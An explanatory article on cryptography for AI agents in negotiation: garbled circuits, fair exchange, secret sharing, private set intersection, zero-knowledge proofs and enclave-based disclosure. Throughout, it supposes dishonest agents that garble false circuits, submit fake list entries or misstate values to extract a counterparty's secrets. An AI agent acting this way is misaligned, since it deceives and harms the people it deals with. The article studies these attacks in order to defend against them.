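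Cryptographers have since made the gates even smaller. *Three Halves Make a Whole*, by Rosulek and Roy, reduced an AND gate to about 25 bytes. *BitGC Made (More) Efficient*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), reduced it to 5 bits, but its scheme took two minutes on one processor core to garble a standard encryption circuit into 4 kilobytes. These savings matter little for a single price comparison, because the transfers already use more data than the gates.

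### When the other side cheats

The protocol so far is secure only against semi-honest agents. A dishonest buyer's agent could garble a different circuit, such as one that outputs a bit of the seller's limit, and the seller's agent would not notice because every encrypted table looks random. It could also tamper with a single transfer by offering the correct label for 0 and an invalid one for 1. The seller's agent could then finish only if its input bit for that transfer was 0, so the buyer's agent would learn the bit by seeing whether it finishes.

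One remedy is for the buyer's agent to prepare many copies of the circuit. The seller's agent picks some at random, demands everything needed to check them, and evaluates the rest. Newer protocols avoid most of this copying by authenticating the values on the wires. *Actively Secure Half-Gates with Minimum Overhead under Duplex Networks* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that cuts traffic in one direction to 261 bits per AND gate with 128-bit labels, compared with 256 for half-gates. The total for both directions is 301 bits, 18 percent more than half-gates, when a cheater is allowed a one-in-a-trillion chance of success.

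Those figures are averages over large circuits. A comparison with 32 gates would have a higher overhead per gate, because fewer gates share the set-up. But even if malicious security multiplied the traffic by a thousand, the comparison would need less than 5 megabytes, so commercial rivals have little reason to go without malicious security.

### Leaving with the answer

The seller's agent still learns the result first. It can then disconnect without returning the final label. The seller's agent would know that the buyer would pay at least $225,000, while the buyer would know only that the connection dropped. Malicious security does not usually prevent this, because the standard definition for two parties allows a cheater to quit after seeing the output. A protocol is completely fair if neither side can get the result unless the other does too.

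In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that two parties cannot toss a fair coin just by exchanging messages, because one of them can always bias the outcome by quitting at the right moment. They can't compute XOR fairly either, since the XOR of two random bits is a fair coin toss. But in *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, Gordon, Hazay and colleagues (2008) showed that some interesting functions can be computed fairly without an honest majority, including the millionaires' problem over a small range. They write that cryptographers had assumed for two decades that this was impossible.

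Suppose there are 60 possible limits on the house price, from $201,000 to $260,000 in steps of $1,000, and a tie counts as no deal. An ordinary secure computation first creates two lists of 60 slots. The buyer's list has the answer in slot 35, which matches the $235,000 limit, and the seller's has it in slot 25. Every other slot is blank. The computation splits each slot into two random-looking halves and gives one to each side, with tags that expose any tampering.

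The agents then exchange halves for 60 rounds. In each round, the seller's agent sends the half that opens the buyer's next slot, and the buyer's agent then sends the half that opens the seller's. The seller therefore learns the answer in round 25 and the buyer in round 35.

If the seller's agent leaves after round 25, the buyer's agent assumes that the seller's limit was $225,000, the price matching the last completed round. It then makes the comparison itself and gets the correct answer, yes. If the seller's agent leaves after round 29, the buyer's agent assumes $229,000 and still gets a yes. After round 35, the buyer's agent has the answer even if the seller's agent leaves. If the seller's agent quits after round 9, the buyer's agent assumes $209,000, but the seller's agent has learned nothing and could have produced the same outcome by entering $209,000 in an honest run. The seller has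 similar protection if the buyer's agent leaves.

However, the number of rounds grows with the number of possible prices. If each round takes a twentieth of a second, 60 rounds take three seconds. Pricing the house to the dollar would take 50 minutes, and covering a full 32-bit range would take nearly seven years. A posted price needs only two rounds, because each side has just two possible inputs, accept and refuse.

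For larger ranges, Gordon and Katz studied a weaker guarantee that limits how much a party can gain by leaving early (*Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, 2008). They proved that even this is impossible for some functions with enormous numbers of both inputs and outputs, but that result doesn't apply to a comparison, which has only two outputs.

Even complete fairness only gives both sides the answer. It can't force a seller who has disconnected to sell the house, so the parties still need a contract or a deposit. To get complete fairness, they can bring in more computers. Gordon and colleagues note that participants can compute any function with complete fairness if they can broadcast messages to each other and most of them are honest.

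### Sharing the numbers among several computers

Secret sharing suits these larger groups. Each computer receives a random-looking piece, called a share, of every secret number. If the buyer's limit is $235,000, written as 235, the buyer's agent could give 612 to one computer and 623 to another. The shares add up to 1,235, and dropping the leading 1 leaves 235. Either share alone is consistent with any limit. The seller's 225 could likewise be split into 840 and 385.

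Each computer can subtract the seller's share from the buyer's without contacting the other. They get 772 and 238 (adding 1,000 to avoid a negative number), which sum to 1,010. Dropping the 1,000 leaves 10, which represents the $10,000 overlap. Publishing the overlap would reveal each limit to the other side, so the computers have to find out whether it is negative without revealing it. They can add a large random number whose binary digits they also hold in shares, reveal the disguised total, and use their shares of the digits to learn only whether the overlap is negative.

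With secret sharing, addition takes almost no work, but comparisons take several rounds of messages. A garbled circuit needs only a few rounds however large it is, so it is better suited to two distant parties comparing two numbers. Secret sharing works better for adding up inputs from hundreds of participants. They can send their shares to a few servers and go offline.

Danish farmers used secret sharing in January 2008 to trade contracts for growing sugar beets. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes the auction as the first large practical use of MPC. Farmers did not want Danisco, the country's only beet processor, to see their bids, because the bids showed how productive they were and Danisco was renegotiating their contracts. Danisco would not let the farmers' side run the auction alone, because some contracts served as security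 for debts that farmers owed it. Three organisations therefore each ran a server: Danisco, the growers' association DKS, and SIMAP, the research project that built the system.

The farmer's software split each bid among the servers using Shamir secret sharing. For each number in the bid, it picked a random straight line that crossed the vertical axis at that number, and gave each server one point on the line. A server could learn nothing about the number from its own point, but any two servers could have combined their points to find the line and read the bid. The system was secure only against semi-honest servers, which follow the protocol but may try to learn secrets from the data they receive. Bogetoft and colleagues explain that none of the three organisations seriously expected the others to attack the system, but none wanted to be responsible for holding the data.

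Each bid listed how much the farmer would buy or sell at each of 4,000 prices. There were 1,229 bidders, and Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) reports about 2,400 bids. The servers added up supply and demand at each price and searched for the price where the two met. Each comparison halved the remaining range, so about 12 comparisons were enough. The servers could publish the result of each comparison because anyone could work it out from the final price.

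*Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, in ERCIM News, reports that the computation took about thirty minutes and set a price of 199 kroner. Production rights for about 25,000 tons of beets were sold. In separate timing runs with random bids, Bogetoft and colleagues found that once there were 500 bidders, decrypting the bids into shares took longer than comparing totals. Of the farmers surveyed, 78 percent agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important.

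The organisations ran the auction successfully a second time. *Efficient and Confidential Reallocation of Contracts* (Bogetoft and Nielsen, 2012) lists negotiation among the technology's other potential uses. A system similar to the house sale is Prime Match, which the bank J.P. Morgan was running by 2023. It uses secure comparisons to pair clients who want to buy and sell the same shares, and reveals nothing about orders that find no match. Allen and colleagues count blockchain developers among the first to adopt MPC widely, but a common use there is splitting up the keys that authorise payments, which involves no bargaining. The auction and Prime Match both serve ongoing markets, where an organiser can pay for the software once and spread the cost over many trades. Two agents meeting for a single sale would need software that someone had already built and checked.

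### Several terms at once

Most contracts cover more than a price. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) explains why settling several terms together can help both sides, since each can concede what it values less. Suppose the house seller would accept $8,000 less for two more months in the house, and the delay would cost the buyer only $2,000. The seller's minimum becomes $217,000 and the buyer's maximum becomes $233,000, so the overlap grows from $10,000 to $16,000.

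When there are only a few combinations, a garbled circuit can check them all. For example, three moving dates, each with or without a repair warranty, make six packages. Each side enters a limit price for every package, and the circuit outputs the package with the largest overlap, if there is any overlap. Based on Kolesnikov and colleagues' gate counts, this takes about 520 AND gates, or 17 kilobytes plus the oblivious transfers.

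But ten terms with five options each make nearly ten million packages. The circuit would grow to about 30 gigabytes, and neither principal could write down that many limits, so the protocol has to search for a good package instead of checking every one.

Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi (2025), in *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, built a protocol that lets 2 to 17 agents search privately for an agreement. In their model, an agreement is a list of items to include or leave out, and each included item uses up part of a shared budget. Each agent scores the items privately, and the protocol looks for a list within the budget that has a high total score. The agents split their scores between two mediators, and a third mediator generates candidate agreements.

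The search begins with a random affordable list, adds or removes one item at a time, and keeps the change if the total score rises. It can get stuck on a list that no single change would improve. A second version, simulated annealing, therefore sometimes accepts a worse list, but less often as the search goes on. An earlier protocol by Fujita, Ito and Klein hid the scores but showed every candidate and whether it replaced the previous one, so agents could infer each other's preferences much as they can from a series of offers. The protocol by Sakuma and colleagues reveals only the final agreement and its total score.

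The extra secrecy requires much more time and communication. With 17 agents, simulated annealing took 10,659 seconds, or almost three hours, compared with 677 seconds at the earlier level of privacy. Traffic rose from 71 gigabytes to about 2.3 terabytes. Everything ran on one laptop, so these times include no network delays. Sending 2.3 terabytes over a single gigabit connection would take another five hours. Some of this overhead may be avoidable, because the software used a protocol with malicious security even though the design assumes semi-honest mediators.

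With 16 agents, generating random numbers took 70 percent of the measured time, proposing candidates took 11 percent, and updating the stored agreements took 8 percent. The measured steps took about 500 seconds with 8 agents and about 7,500 with 16, a fifteenfold increase. Sakuma and colleagues estimate that the running time grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, which looks optimistic because doubling the agents would then only quadruple the time.

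The design also requires trusting the two mediators who hold the scores, since they could recover every score by pooling their shares. An agent can shift the result in its favor by exaggerating how much it values an item, just as traders misstate their limit prices. With only two agents, the measured steps took about a minute, which is fast enough for a buyer and seller with too many terms to list in a circuit, if they can find two mediators who won't collude.

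## Finding matches and proving claims without opening the records

Comparing limit prices only makes sense if the two sides have something to trade. A manufacturer's agent that contacts a new supplier has to find out whether the supplier stocks the right parts, and whether to believe what the supplier's agent says about the company. Companies usually settle both questions by opening their records, but a purchasing list can reveal a product the manufacturer has not announced, and a factory's energy records can reveal how much business the supplier does.

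### Matching two lists

Suppose the manufacturer wants bearings, hinges and valves, and the supplier offers bearings, motors, pumps and valves. The agents could hash every part name and compare the hashes, which look random. Some humanitarian organisations do this with personal details to find people who have registered for aid twice. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) explains that this gives little protection, because anyone who receives the hashes can hash every plausible entry and see which ones match.

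Private set intersection prevents this by mixing a secret from each side into the comparison. According to *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (Gong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the earliest version built on Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on an encryption key over a public line. Both agents turn each part name into a number with the same public hash function. Each agent then masks its numbers by raising them to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by a public prime. In this toy version, the prime is 107, the manufacturer's secret power is 3 and the supplier's is 7. "Bearing" hashes to 14. The manufacturer cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 69.

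| Part | Hash | Masked by manufacturer | Masked by supplier | Masked by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing (both lists) | 14 | 69 | 100 | 85 |
| Hinge (wanted only) | 37 | 42 | – | 99 |
| Valve (both lists) | 62 | 39 | 35 | 75 |
| Motor (offered only) | 89 | – | 49 | 56 |
| Pump (offered only) | 13 | – | 79 | 90 |

The exchange then takes four steps:

1. The manufacturer's agent sends its masked list: 69, 42, 39.
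2. The supplier's agent raises each number to the power 7 and returns the results in the same order: 85, 99, 75. It also sends its own masked list, shuffled: 35, 49, 100, 79.
3. The manufacturer's agent raises the supplier's numbers to the power 3 and gets 75, 56, 85, 90.
4. It looks for numbers that appear in both doubly masked lists. These are 85 and 75, the first and third entries on its own list, so the supplier has bearings and valves.

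The method works because masking in either order gives the same result, so (14³)⁷ and (14⁷)³ both equal 14²¹. The manufacturer's agent also sees 56 and 90, but it can't test whether either one stands for a motor without the supplier's secret power. With a prime as small as 107, it could find that power by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers hundreds of bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the power from those on an ordinary computer.

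If the supplier's agent shuffles the list it returns in step 2, the manufacturer's agent still finds two matches but can't tell which of its parts they are. The manufacturer may not even need the count, only whether the supplier stocks at least 40 of 50 parts. A threshold protocol counts the matches inside a secure computation, such as a garbled circuit, and reveals only whether the total reaches 40. Some threshold protocols also reveal the matching items when it does.

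The version in the table is secure only against semi-honest parties. A dishonest supplier's agent could return junk in step 2 to hide a match. Newer protocols are secure against malicious parties and run fast, and exact matching is now a mature technology. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) lists two uses already in service: finding which of a person's contacts have joined an app, and checking passwords against lists of stolen ones.

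### Long lists and false lists

Each side can still count the other's entries. In the example, the supplier learns that the manufacturer needs three kinds of part, which could matter if it needed thirty last year. The agents can hide the true counts by adding random dummy entries to their lists until they reach an agreed size.

False entries are a bigger problem. If the industry catalogue contains 20,000 parts, the manufacturer's agent could enter all of them, and the "matches" would be the supplier's complete stock list. Malicious security does not prevent this, as Gong and colleagues point out, just as it does not prevent false limit prices. In their example, a supplier adds fictitious product identifiers to a shared inventory check to find out what another supplier holds.

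A cap on list length helps, but at 100 entries per run an agent could still copy the catalogue in 200 runs, so the parties also need the limit on repeated runs described earlier. Padding weakens the cap if the agreed list size is generous, because a dishonest agent can fill the dummy slots with real part numbers. Rausch and colleagues face the same attack in aid registration, where someone who gains control of one organisation's system could query names one after another. They conclude that only rate limits can contain it.

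Markets with many participants have a related weakness. *Privacy Attacks on Stable Marriage* (2026) considers a server that collects each participant's ranking of possible partners and then pairs the participants. A dishonest group can coordinate false rankings and use the pairings they receive to work out how the honest ones ranked them.

Certified inputs are a stronger defence. In authorised PSI, a party can match only items that an authority trusted by both sides has signed. Gong and colleagues extend the check to both parties' lists, using a Merkle tree. The tree hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one root hash remains. Changing any entry changes the root, and about ten hashes are enough to show that an entry belongs to a list of 1,000. A supplier that registered its root last month therefore can't add parts today to probe a new customer's list.

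The root does not show that last month's list was true, however, so somebody still has to vouch for it. An auditor can walk through a warehouse and sign a stock list, but a purchasing list records what the manufacturer intends to buy, which no outsider can inspect in the same way. Protection against false purchasing lists will probably have to come mainly from caps on entries and runs.

### Parts that are nearly the same

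Exact matching treats "M8 bolt, 40 mm" and "bolt M8x40" as different items. The agents can agree to use standard part numbers, but some parts have none, and matching by number misses a different part that would do the same job.

Fuzzy PSI represents each item as a point and reports a match when two points lie within a chosen distance of each other. The approach in *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* first pairs points that might be close, then privately checks the distance between the points in each pair. Cryptographers introduced fuzzy PSI twenty years ago, but *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (2026) still describes the field as young and says efficiency problems hinder deployment.

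The aid-registration system in *xDup* comes closest to practical use. It turns each person's name, birth date and other details into a string of bits (an embedding), so that similar records produce strings that differ in only a few positions. Fuzzy PSI then finds pairs of strings that differ by less than a set amount. Rausch and colleagues designed the system for programmes of up to about 100,000 people and batches of about 2,000 new registrations. A run at that size takes three hours, 84 times faster than existing methods, and the system missed 0.6 percent of duplicates. The test data were synthetic, with duplicates modelled on common errors, so the system could miss more duplicates in messier real records.

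Three hours would be acceptable for a manufacturer choosing a supplier. But an embedding that matches misspelled names won't match two differently named seals that fit the same pump. Embeddings that capture meaning usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and Rausch and colleagues note that existing fuzzy protocols for ordinary geometric distance work poorly with that many. Looser matching also helps a dishonest agent, because each false entry now matches everything near it.

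Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, have a language model read both lists inside an enclave instead of matching by distance. In one example, a bank has flagged a customer who makes deposits just under $10,000, and another has flagged an account that splits deposits to stay below a threshold. A model can recognise these as the same pattern and report only the shared category. Running the model under encryption instead would take hundreds of seconds per token (a word or piece of a word).

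The enclave hides the lists, but the model can still quote from them in its answers. Duddu and He therefore train the model to resist requests for the lists' contents and add a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. They report negligible leakage and a loss of less than six percentage points on other tasks. These results don't cover attacks on the hardware.

A model can also get the match wrong. In another of their examples, three parties ask which classes of drug they all prescribe, and the intended answer is anticoagulants and NSAIDs (anti-inflammatory painkillers). But one party's list contains only naproxen, an NSAID, and clopidogrel, which pharmacologists class as an antiplatelet drug, not an anticoagulant. Only that party could spot the mistake, because the other two never see its list.

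Other research on AI agents has them find matches by talking to each other. *CalBench* (2026) gives each agent a private calendar, has the agents arrange meetings through direct messages and group chats, and scores how much they reveal. Privacy then depends on what the models write. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) removes that dependence by encrypting data before an agent can pass it on. In the paper's example, an assistant confuses two employees, Aron and Aaron, and sends a manager the wrong person's salary, but the manager has no key to decrypt it. Across 914 test scenarios, the agents reasoned correctly at least 84 percent of the time, and no protected data leaked even when they failed. This guarantee covers only data that someone has tagged with the right access rule.

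*AgentCrypt* handles retrieval and calculation, not list matching, but the same division of labour would suit PSI. Ordinary code can hold the purchasing list, run the protocol and pass only the matches to the language model, so the model has no other entries to reveal in conversation.

### Proving that emissions are below a limit

Once the parts match, the manufacturer may have conditions. Suppose it will buy only if its orders cause at most 40 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at the supplier's factory. Man, Jaffer and colleagues (2025), in *Emission Impossible*, worked out how a company can prove such figures, using data centres and their customers as the example. Their formula carries over to a factory:

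customer's emissions = carbon intensity of the electricity × total energy used × customer's share

If the factory uses 400,000 kilowatt-hours a year, each kilowatt-hour causes 0.25 kg of emissions, and the manufacturer accounts for 30 percent of the factory's use, the manufacturer's share of the emissions is 30 tonnes a year. The supplier wants to hide the energy figure and the share, because they reveal how busy the factory is and how much it depends on this customer.

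The electricity meter signs its reading with a built-in key, and the power company signs the carbon intensity. The two agents agree on a public program that checks the signatures, multiplies the three numbers and compares the result with 40,000 kg. The supplier's agent runs the program on the hidden data and produces a zero-knowledge proof that every check passed. The manufacturer's agent verifies the proof using only the limit and a public key it trusts. In the original design by Man and colleagues, the customer also sees its emissions figure, which the added comparison hides. *OreProof* (2026) describes the same kind of threshold proof for the origins of critical minerals.

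Proof systems work with equations, so the program has to express "less than" as equations. It subtracts the emissions from the limit, which leaves 10,000, and requires the supplier's agent to write this difference in 16 binary digits. It then checks that each digit *b* satisfies *b*(*b* − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1, and that the digits together represent the difference. If the emissions were above the limit, the difference would be negative, and the proof system's arithmetic would wrap it around to an enormous positive number that doesn't fit into 16 digits.

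The proof system then combines all these equations into a few equations between polynomials. If every step is right, the two sides of each equation are the same polynomial. A wrong step makes the two sides differ in at least one equation, and two different polynomials agree at very few points, so checking them at one unpredictable point among more than 10⁷⁰ will almost certainly expose a false claim. Random terms added to the polynomials keep the checked values from revealing the hidden numbers. Groth16, a popular system that produces very small proofs, needs a preparatory step that other systems don't. Anyone who kept the secret values from that step could forge proofs, so the supplier must not carry it out alone.

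These proofs are now cheap. Man and Kleppmann (2026), in a later paper also called *Emission Impossible*, estimate that a data-centre operator with a million customers would pay $150 a month, plus one cent for each customer who asks for a verifiable report. The proof is 37 kilobytes, and a customer can check it in less than a second. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) identifies the remaining obstacles as the complexity of the cryptography and companies' unfamiliarity with it.

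### Who signed the reading

The proof shows only that the arithmetic is correct. A supplier that made up an energy reading of 100,000 kilowatt-hours could still produce a valid proof that the manufacturer's share came to 7.5 tonnes. The signature connects the reading to a meter, and the buyer can rely on it only as far as they trust whoever controls the signing key.

Man and colleagues build this trust with a chain of signatures. The meter's maker signs the meter's key, and a certificate authority signs the maker's key after checking that the company is genuine. The proof confirms the whole chain but shows the buyer only the authority's key, so the buyer doesn't learn which meter or power company the factory uses. The signed record must also name the factory and the period, or the supplier could reuse last year's better figures.

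Data with a genuine signature can still be wrong. Allen and colleagues make the same point about oracles, the components that fetch outside data for blockchain programs. An oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. With emissions, the supplier could leave out a meter, wire one incorrectly, or use another region's carbon intensity. It could also shrink the manufacturer's share by inventing customers and assigning emissions to them. Man and colleagues suggest proving that all the shares add up to 100 percent, letting customers look themselves up in a public log, and checking the energy figures against audited payments to suppliers. They still expect to need some manual audits.

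A signature is most convincing when the signer would lose from an error in the supplier's favour. The power company bills from the same meter, so it has a reason to make sure the meter doesn't read low. A bank has similar reasons to get a balance right. For a claim about defect rates, the only record may come from the supplier's own sensors, and a proof based on them adds little to the supplier's word. Still, the alternative is often no verification. Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* states that no third party has verified or assured customers' individual emissions figures.

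### Proofs in agents' negotiations

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), announced on 9 November 2026, is studying whether proofs like these would help AI agents reach agreements. It has a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a manufacturer's agent dealing with an unknown supplier's agent, which makes claims about the supplier's production, carbon footprint and finances. Human auditors can check such claims, but they are too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate in large numbers.

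The centre hypothesises that agents able to verify each other's claims cryptographically will reach agreements that humans, or agents without cryptography, would not. Efficient proofs alone would not confirm this, because a deal can also fail over price or because no trustworthy source has signed the relevant record. A fair test would give the same negotiations to agents with and without proofs and count the good and bad deals in each group. ARIA is also funding the Arena, a public testing ground for agents that coordinate and negotiate, which its *Scaling Trust* programme expects to open in early 2027.

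*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a negotiating agent with built-in proofs that runs mainly on the user's device. Before bargaining, two agents use secure computation to check whether their price ranges overlap, which takes 120 milliseconds. Each offer then carries a zero-knowledge proof that the price lies between the agent's private minimum and maximum. Generating the proof takes 80 milliseconds on a fast device. In simulated insurance and purchasing negotiations based on two public datasets, the system reached acceptable deals 87 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for a version that ran entirely in the cloud.

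The speeds suggest that the cryptography won't delay a negotiation, but the privacy result is much weaker. Roy and Singh report that the system exposed 14 bits of data, compared with 256 for the cloud version, but acknowledge that this figure excludes what the pattern of offers reveals. When they removed the negotiation protocol, including its proofs, the measured exposure stayed at 14 bits, so the improvement over the cloud version must come from keeping data on the device. The system still sends cases to a cloud model when the local model has low confidence, although Roy and Singh specify that financial data stays on the device.

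It is also unclear what the other side gains from the proofs. Nobody signs an agent's minimum and maximum, so a dishonest agent can set them wide enough to cover any offer. The other side learns only that the offer meets conditions the agent chose for itself, whereas the emissions proof answers the buyer's question with data that someone else signed. An auditor could still use the proofs to confirm that an agent stayed within limits fixed beforehand.

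### When a proof answers the wrong question or gives too much away

Buyers have to know which questions to ask, as the example of the forklift that turned out to be an elephant showed. Stephenson and colleagues compare the buyer's position to a complicated game of twenty questions in which every answer requires another computation.

This objection has little force for bearings, because buyers have bought millions of them and industry standards list the dimensions, loads and tolerances that matter. An accounting standard likewise defines the emissions figure. If a proof costs only a cent, a supplier that declines to prove low emissions probably doesn't have them, so suppliers are under pressure to provide the proof. The objection is stronger when the product is so new that nobody has a checklist, as with an unfamiliar manufacturing process or an untested drug. A seller can then prove many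 impressive facts and leave out an unfavorable one that the buyer had no reason to ask about.

The other objection comes from sellers, because proving a fact can give competitors valuable information. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Learning only that it had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. A battery company that proves its cell survives 20,000 charges likewise tells competitors that the goal is achievable, even if the proof hides the chemistry.

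Proving a claim can help rivals if they doubted that it was possible or are deciding whether to spend money on it. Proving that a factory emits less than 40 tonnes carries no such risk, because everyone already knows that factories can. The seller can prove a weaker claim, such as that a battery lasts 5,000 charges, but this may not persuade the buyer to pay. Stephenson and colleagues also considered revealing properties in stages, with a payment before each, but they expect this to be very costly and doubt that it could fully protect both sides. If an inventor's main secret is that the invention works at all, even a "yes" must not reach the buyer before a deal. An agent would therefore have to examine the whole secret somewhere it cannot report back from.

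## Showing a secret to an agent that must forget it if no deal follows

Stephenson and colleagues modelled conditional disclosure as a game between an inventor and an investor to find out when the inventor would show the whole secret. The name NDAI combines NDA and AI, because the enclave does what a non-disclosure agreement is supposed to do.

### Why an unprotected inventor shows nothing

In the model, an invention is worth ω if the investor backs it, and only the inventor knows ω. Without the investor, the inventor can get only a fraction α of that value. If ω is 100 and α is 0.4, the inventor can make 40 alone.

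The investor won't pay without seeing anything, so the inventor has to decide how much to show. If the inventor shows a part worth *d*, the investor can pay a price *P* for it or simply take it:

| Investor's choice | Inventor gets | Investor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | *P* + α(ω − *d*) | *d* − *P* |
| Take it without paying | α(ω − *d*) | *d* |

The investor always does better by taking it, by exactly *P*. The inventor would end up with 20 after showing half of the invention and nothing after showing all of it. The inventor therefore shows nothing and makes 40, the investor makes 0, and the remaining 60 is lost.

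The model leaves out contracts, patents and the investor's reputation, all of which give real inventors some protection. So it probably overstates how much an enclave would help an inventor who has a good patent or is dealing with an investor who needs to be trusted in future deals.

### Bargaining inside the enclave

With an enclave, the negotiation has five steps:

1. The inventor learns what the invention is worth.
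2. Both sides choose whether to send an agent into the enclave. If either refuses, they are back in the unprotected game.
3. The investor gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives its agent the invention, or part of it.
4. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over a price. Each then accepts or exits.
5. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either exits, or an agreed time runs out, the enclave deletes everything.

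Stephenson and colleagues use John Nash's bargaining solution to predict the price. It selects the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, compared with what each would have without a deal:

(*P* − αω) × (ω − *P*)

The two gains always add up to (1 − α)ω, which is 60 in the example. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so each side gains 30. The price is 40 + 30 = 70. In general, the inventor receives a share θ of the value:

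*P* = αω + (1 − α)ω/2 = θω, where θ = (1 + α)/2

The inventor now makes 70 instead of 40, and the investor makes 30 instead of 0.

The main theorem states that this is the only equilibrium if the agents serve their principals perfectly and the enclave is secure enough for a secret of this value. The inventor shows everything, the investor pays θω, and both strictly prefer this to having no enclave. Holding back doesn't pay, because each unit of value the inventor shows earns 0.7 and each unit withheld earns only 0.4. (Actual language models may not follow this logic. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, found that some disclosed less after receiving proof that the enclave was secure.)

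Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which ruled out a perfect trading rule for the house sale, doesn't apply here because it assumes that the traders' limits are private, whereas the two agents in the enclave both see the invention and know what it is worth. The model also assumes that both agents know α, which is less realistic, because reading a design doesn't tell the investor's agent how well the inventor could do without the investor. If the inventor's agent convinces the investor's agent that α is 0.6, the price rises to 80.

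The investor can play a similar trick by sending its agent in with a budget of only 50. An inventor who would make 40 alone should still accept, and the investor then gains 50 instead of 30. But the investor loses every invention whose inventor could make more than 50 alone. Stephenson and colleagues add that the inventor can respond by selling only part of the invention. A part worth about 71 has a fair price of 50, so the investor would gain only 21, less than the 30 it would gain with an honest budget. This works only if the invention can be divided, and many can't. Another remedy they mention is to let both sides inspect the budget beforehand.

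### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

Because enclaves get breached, Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among several cloud providers. As with the Danish farmers' bids, any *k* providers can reconstruct the secret by pooling their shares, but fewer than *k* learn nothing. The secret is then safe if no group of *k* providers would profit from stealing it.

Let *q* be the chance that someone detects the theft, and *C* the cost to each provider of being caught. A provider that joins the group gets ω/*k* if nobody notices and loses *C* otherwise. Theft doesn't pay if

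(1 − *q*) × ω/*k* ≤ *q* × *C*

which rearranges to

ω ≤ *k* × *C* × *q*/(1 − *q*)

The model sets the chance of detection at *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^γ), where *p* is the chance of detecting a breach at one provider and *k* is the number of providers in the group. If γ is 1, each breach is a separate chance to catch the group. A larger γ reflects the idea that big conspiracies are harder to hide. With three providers and γ = 2, there are nine separate chances to catch the group instead of three.

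The paper's example has five providers, any three of which can reconstruct the secret, with *p* = 0.005 and γ = 2. To estimate *C*, Stephenson and colleagues start from a forecast that enclave-based cloud services will take in $15 billion a year. A 25 percent profit margin gives $3.75 billion a year, which is worth $37.5 billion today if it continues forever and the discount rate is 10 percent. Each provider's share is a fifth of that, or $7.5 billion, and they assume a provider caught stealing would lose all of it. The first row of the table shows their result, and the next three rows show variations.

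| Assumptions | Chance of detection | Most valuable safe secret |
|---|---|---|
| Three providers must collude, γ = 2 | 4.4% | about $1 billion |
| Three providers must collude, γ = 1 | 1.5% | about $340 million |
| One provider can steal it alone | 0.5% | about $38 million |
| Breaches leave no trace | 0 | nothing |

(The first inequality in the paper's main text contains a misprint. It gives the chance of detection as *p*^*k*, which would fall as more providers joined the plot and would put the limit at about $2,800. Appendix D has the right form.)

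The limit is roughly proportional to *p*, whose value of 0.005 is assumed rather than measured. Stephenson and colleagues call their assumptions somewhat ad hoc. Some look generous, because neither an employee who copies a secret nor an outside hacker would personally lose $7.5 billion. The limit also applies to the total value of everything that a single breach would expose. Forty secrets worth $30 million each would be too much for the five providers, even though each is far below the limit.

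An inventor whose secret is worth more than the hardware can protect can still show part of it. If the hardware can protect only 60 of the 100, the inventor shows 60, receives 42 and keeps the rest, which is worth 16 without the investor. The inventor ends up with 58, compared with 40 without an enclave, and the investor gains 18. As before, this works only if the invention can be divided and the part shown doesn't reveal the rest.

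### Splitting a secret that an agent has to read

Each provider's share looks like random data, so an agent can't judge the invention from one share. The usual solution is to reassemble the secret inside one enclave. That enclave's host can then steal the secret alone while the agents negotiate, so the $38 million limit in the third row applies instead of the $1 billion limit in the first. Splitting still protects the secret while it is stored before the negotiation.

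In principle, the providers could avoid reassembling the secret by running the agent under MPC. But Duddu and He cite a speed of five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so an assessment of 1,000 tokens would take about three and a half days, and a model that small is far too weak to trust with an investment.

The inventor could also give different parts of the invention to agents in different enclaves, each with its own host, and combine their verdicts. This might work for a portfolio of ten unrelated drug candidates, but not for an engine whose value lies in how the parts fit together. Whether the $1 billion figure applies therefore depends on where the agent will read the secret. Even $38 million would cover many early-stage inventions, if the other assumptions hold.

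### When the agents get the price wrong

The theorem assumes perfect agents, but Stephenson and colleagues also consider an investor's agent that misjudges the price by a random amount that averages zero. The budget cap and the acceptance threshold limit the resulting losses. The cap prevents the investor's agent from paying more than θ times the value of the best possible invention, and the threshold makes the inventor's agent refuse anything below θω.

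Suppose inventions are worth anything from 0 to 100 and θ is 0.7, so the cap is 70. For an invention worth 50, the right price is 35.

- If the investor's agent offers 5 too little, the inventor's agent rejects the 30, even though the inventor would make only 20 alone.
- If it offers 10 too much, the investor pays 45 and still gains 5.
- If it tries to offer 50 too much, the cap cuts the price from 85 to 70, and the investor loses 20 instead of 35.

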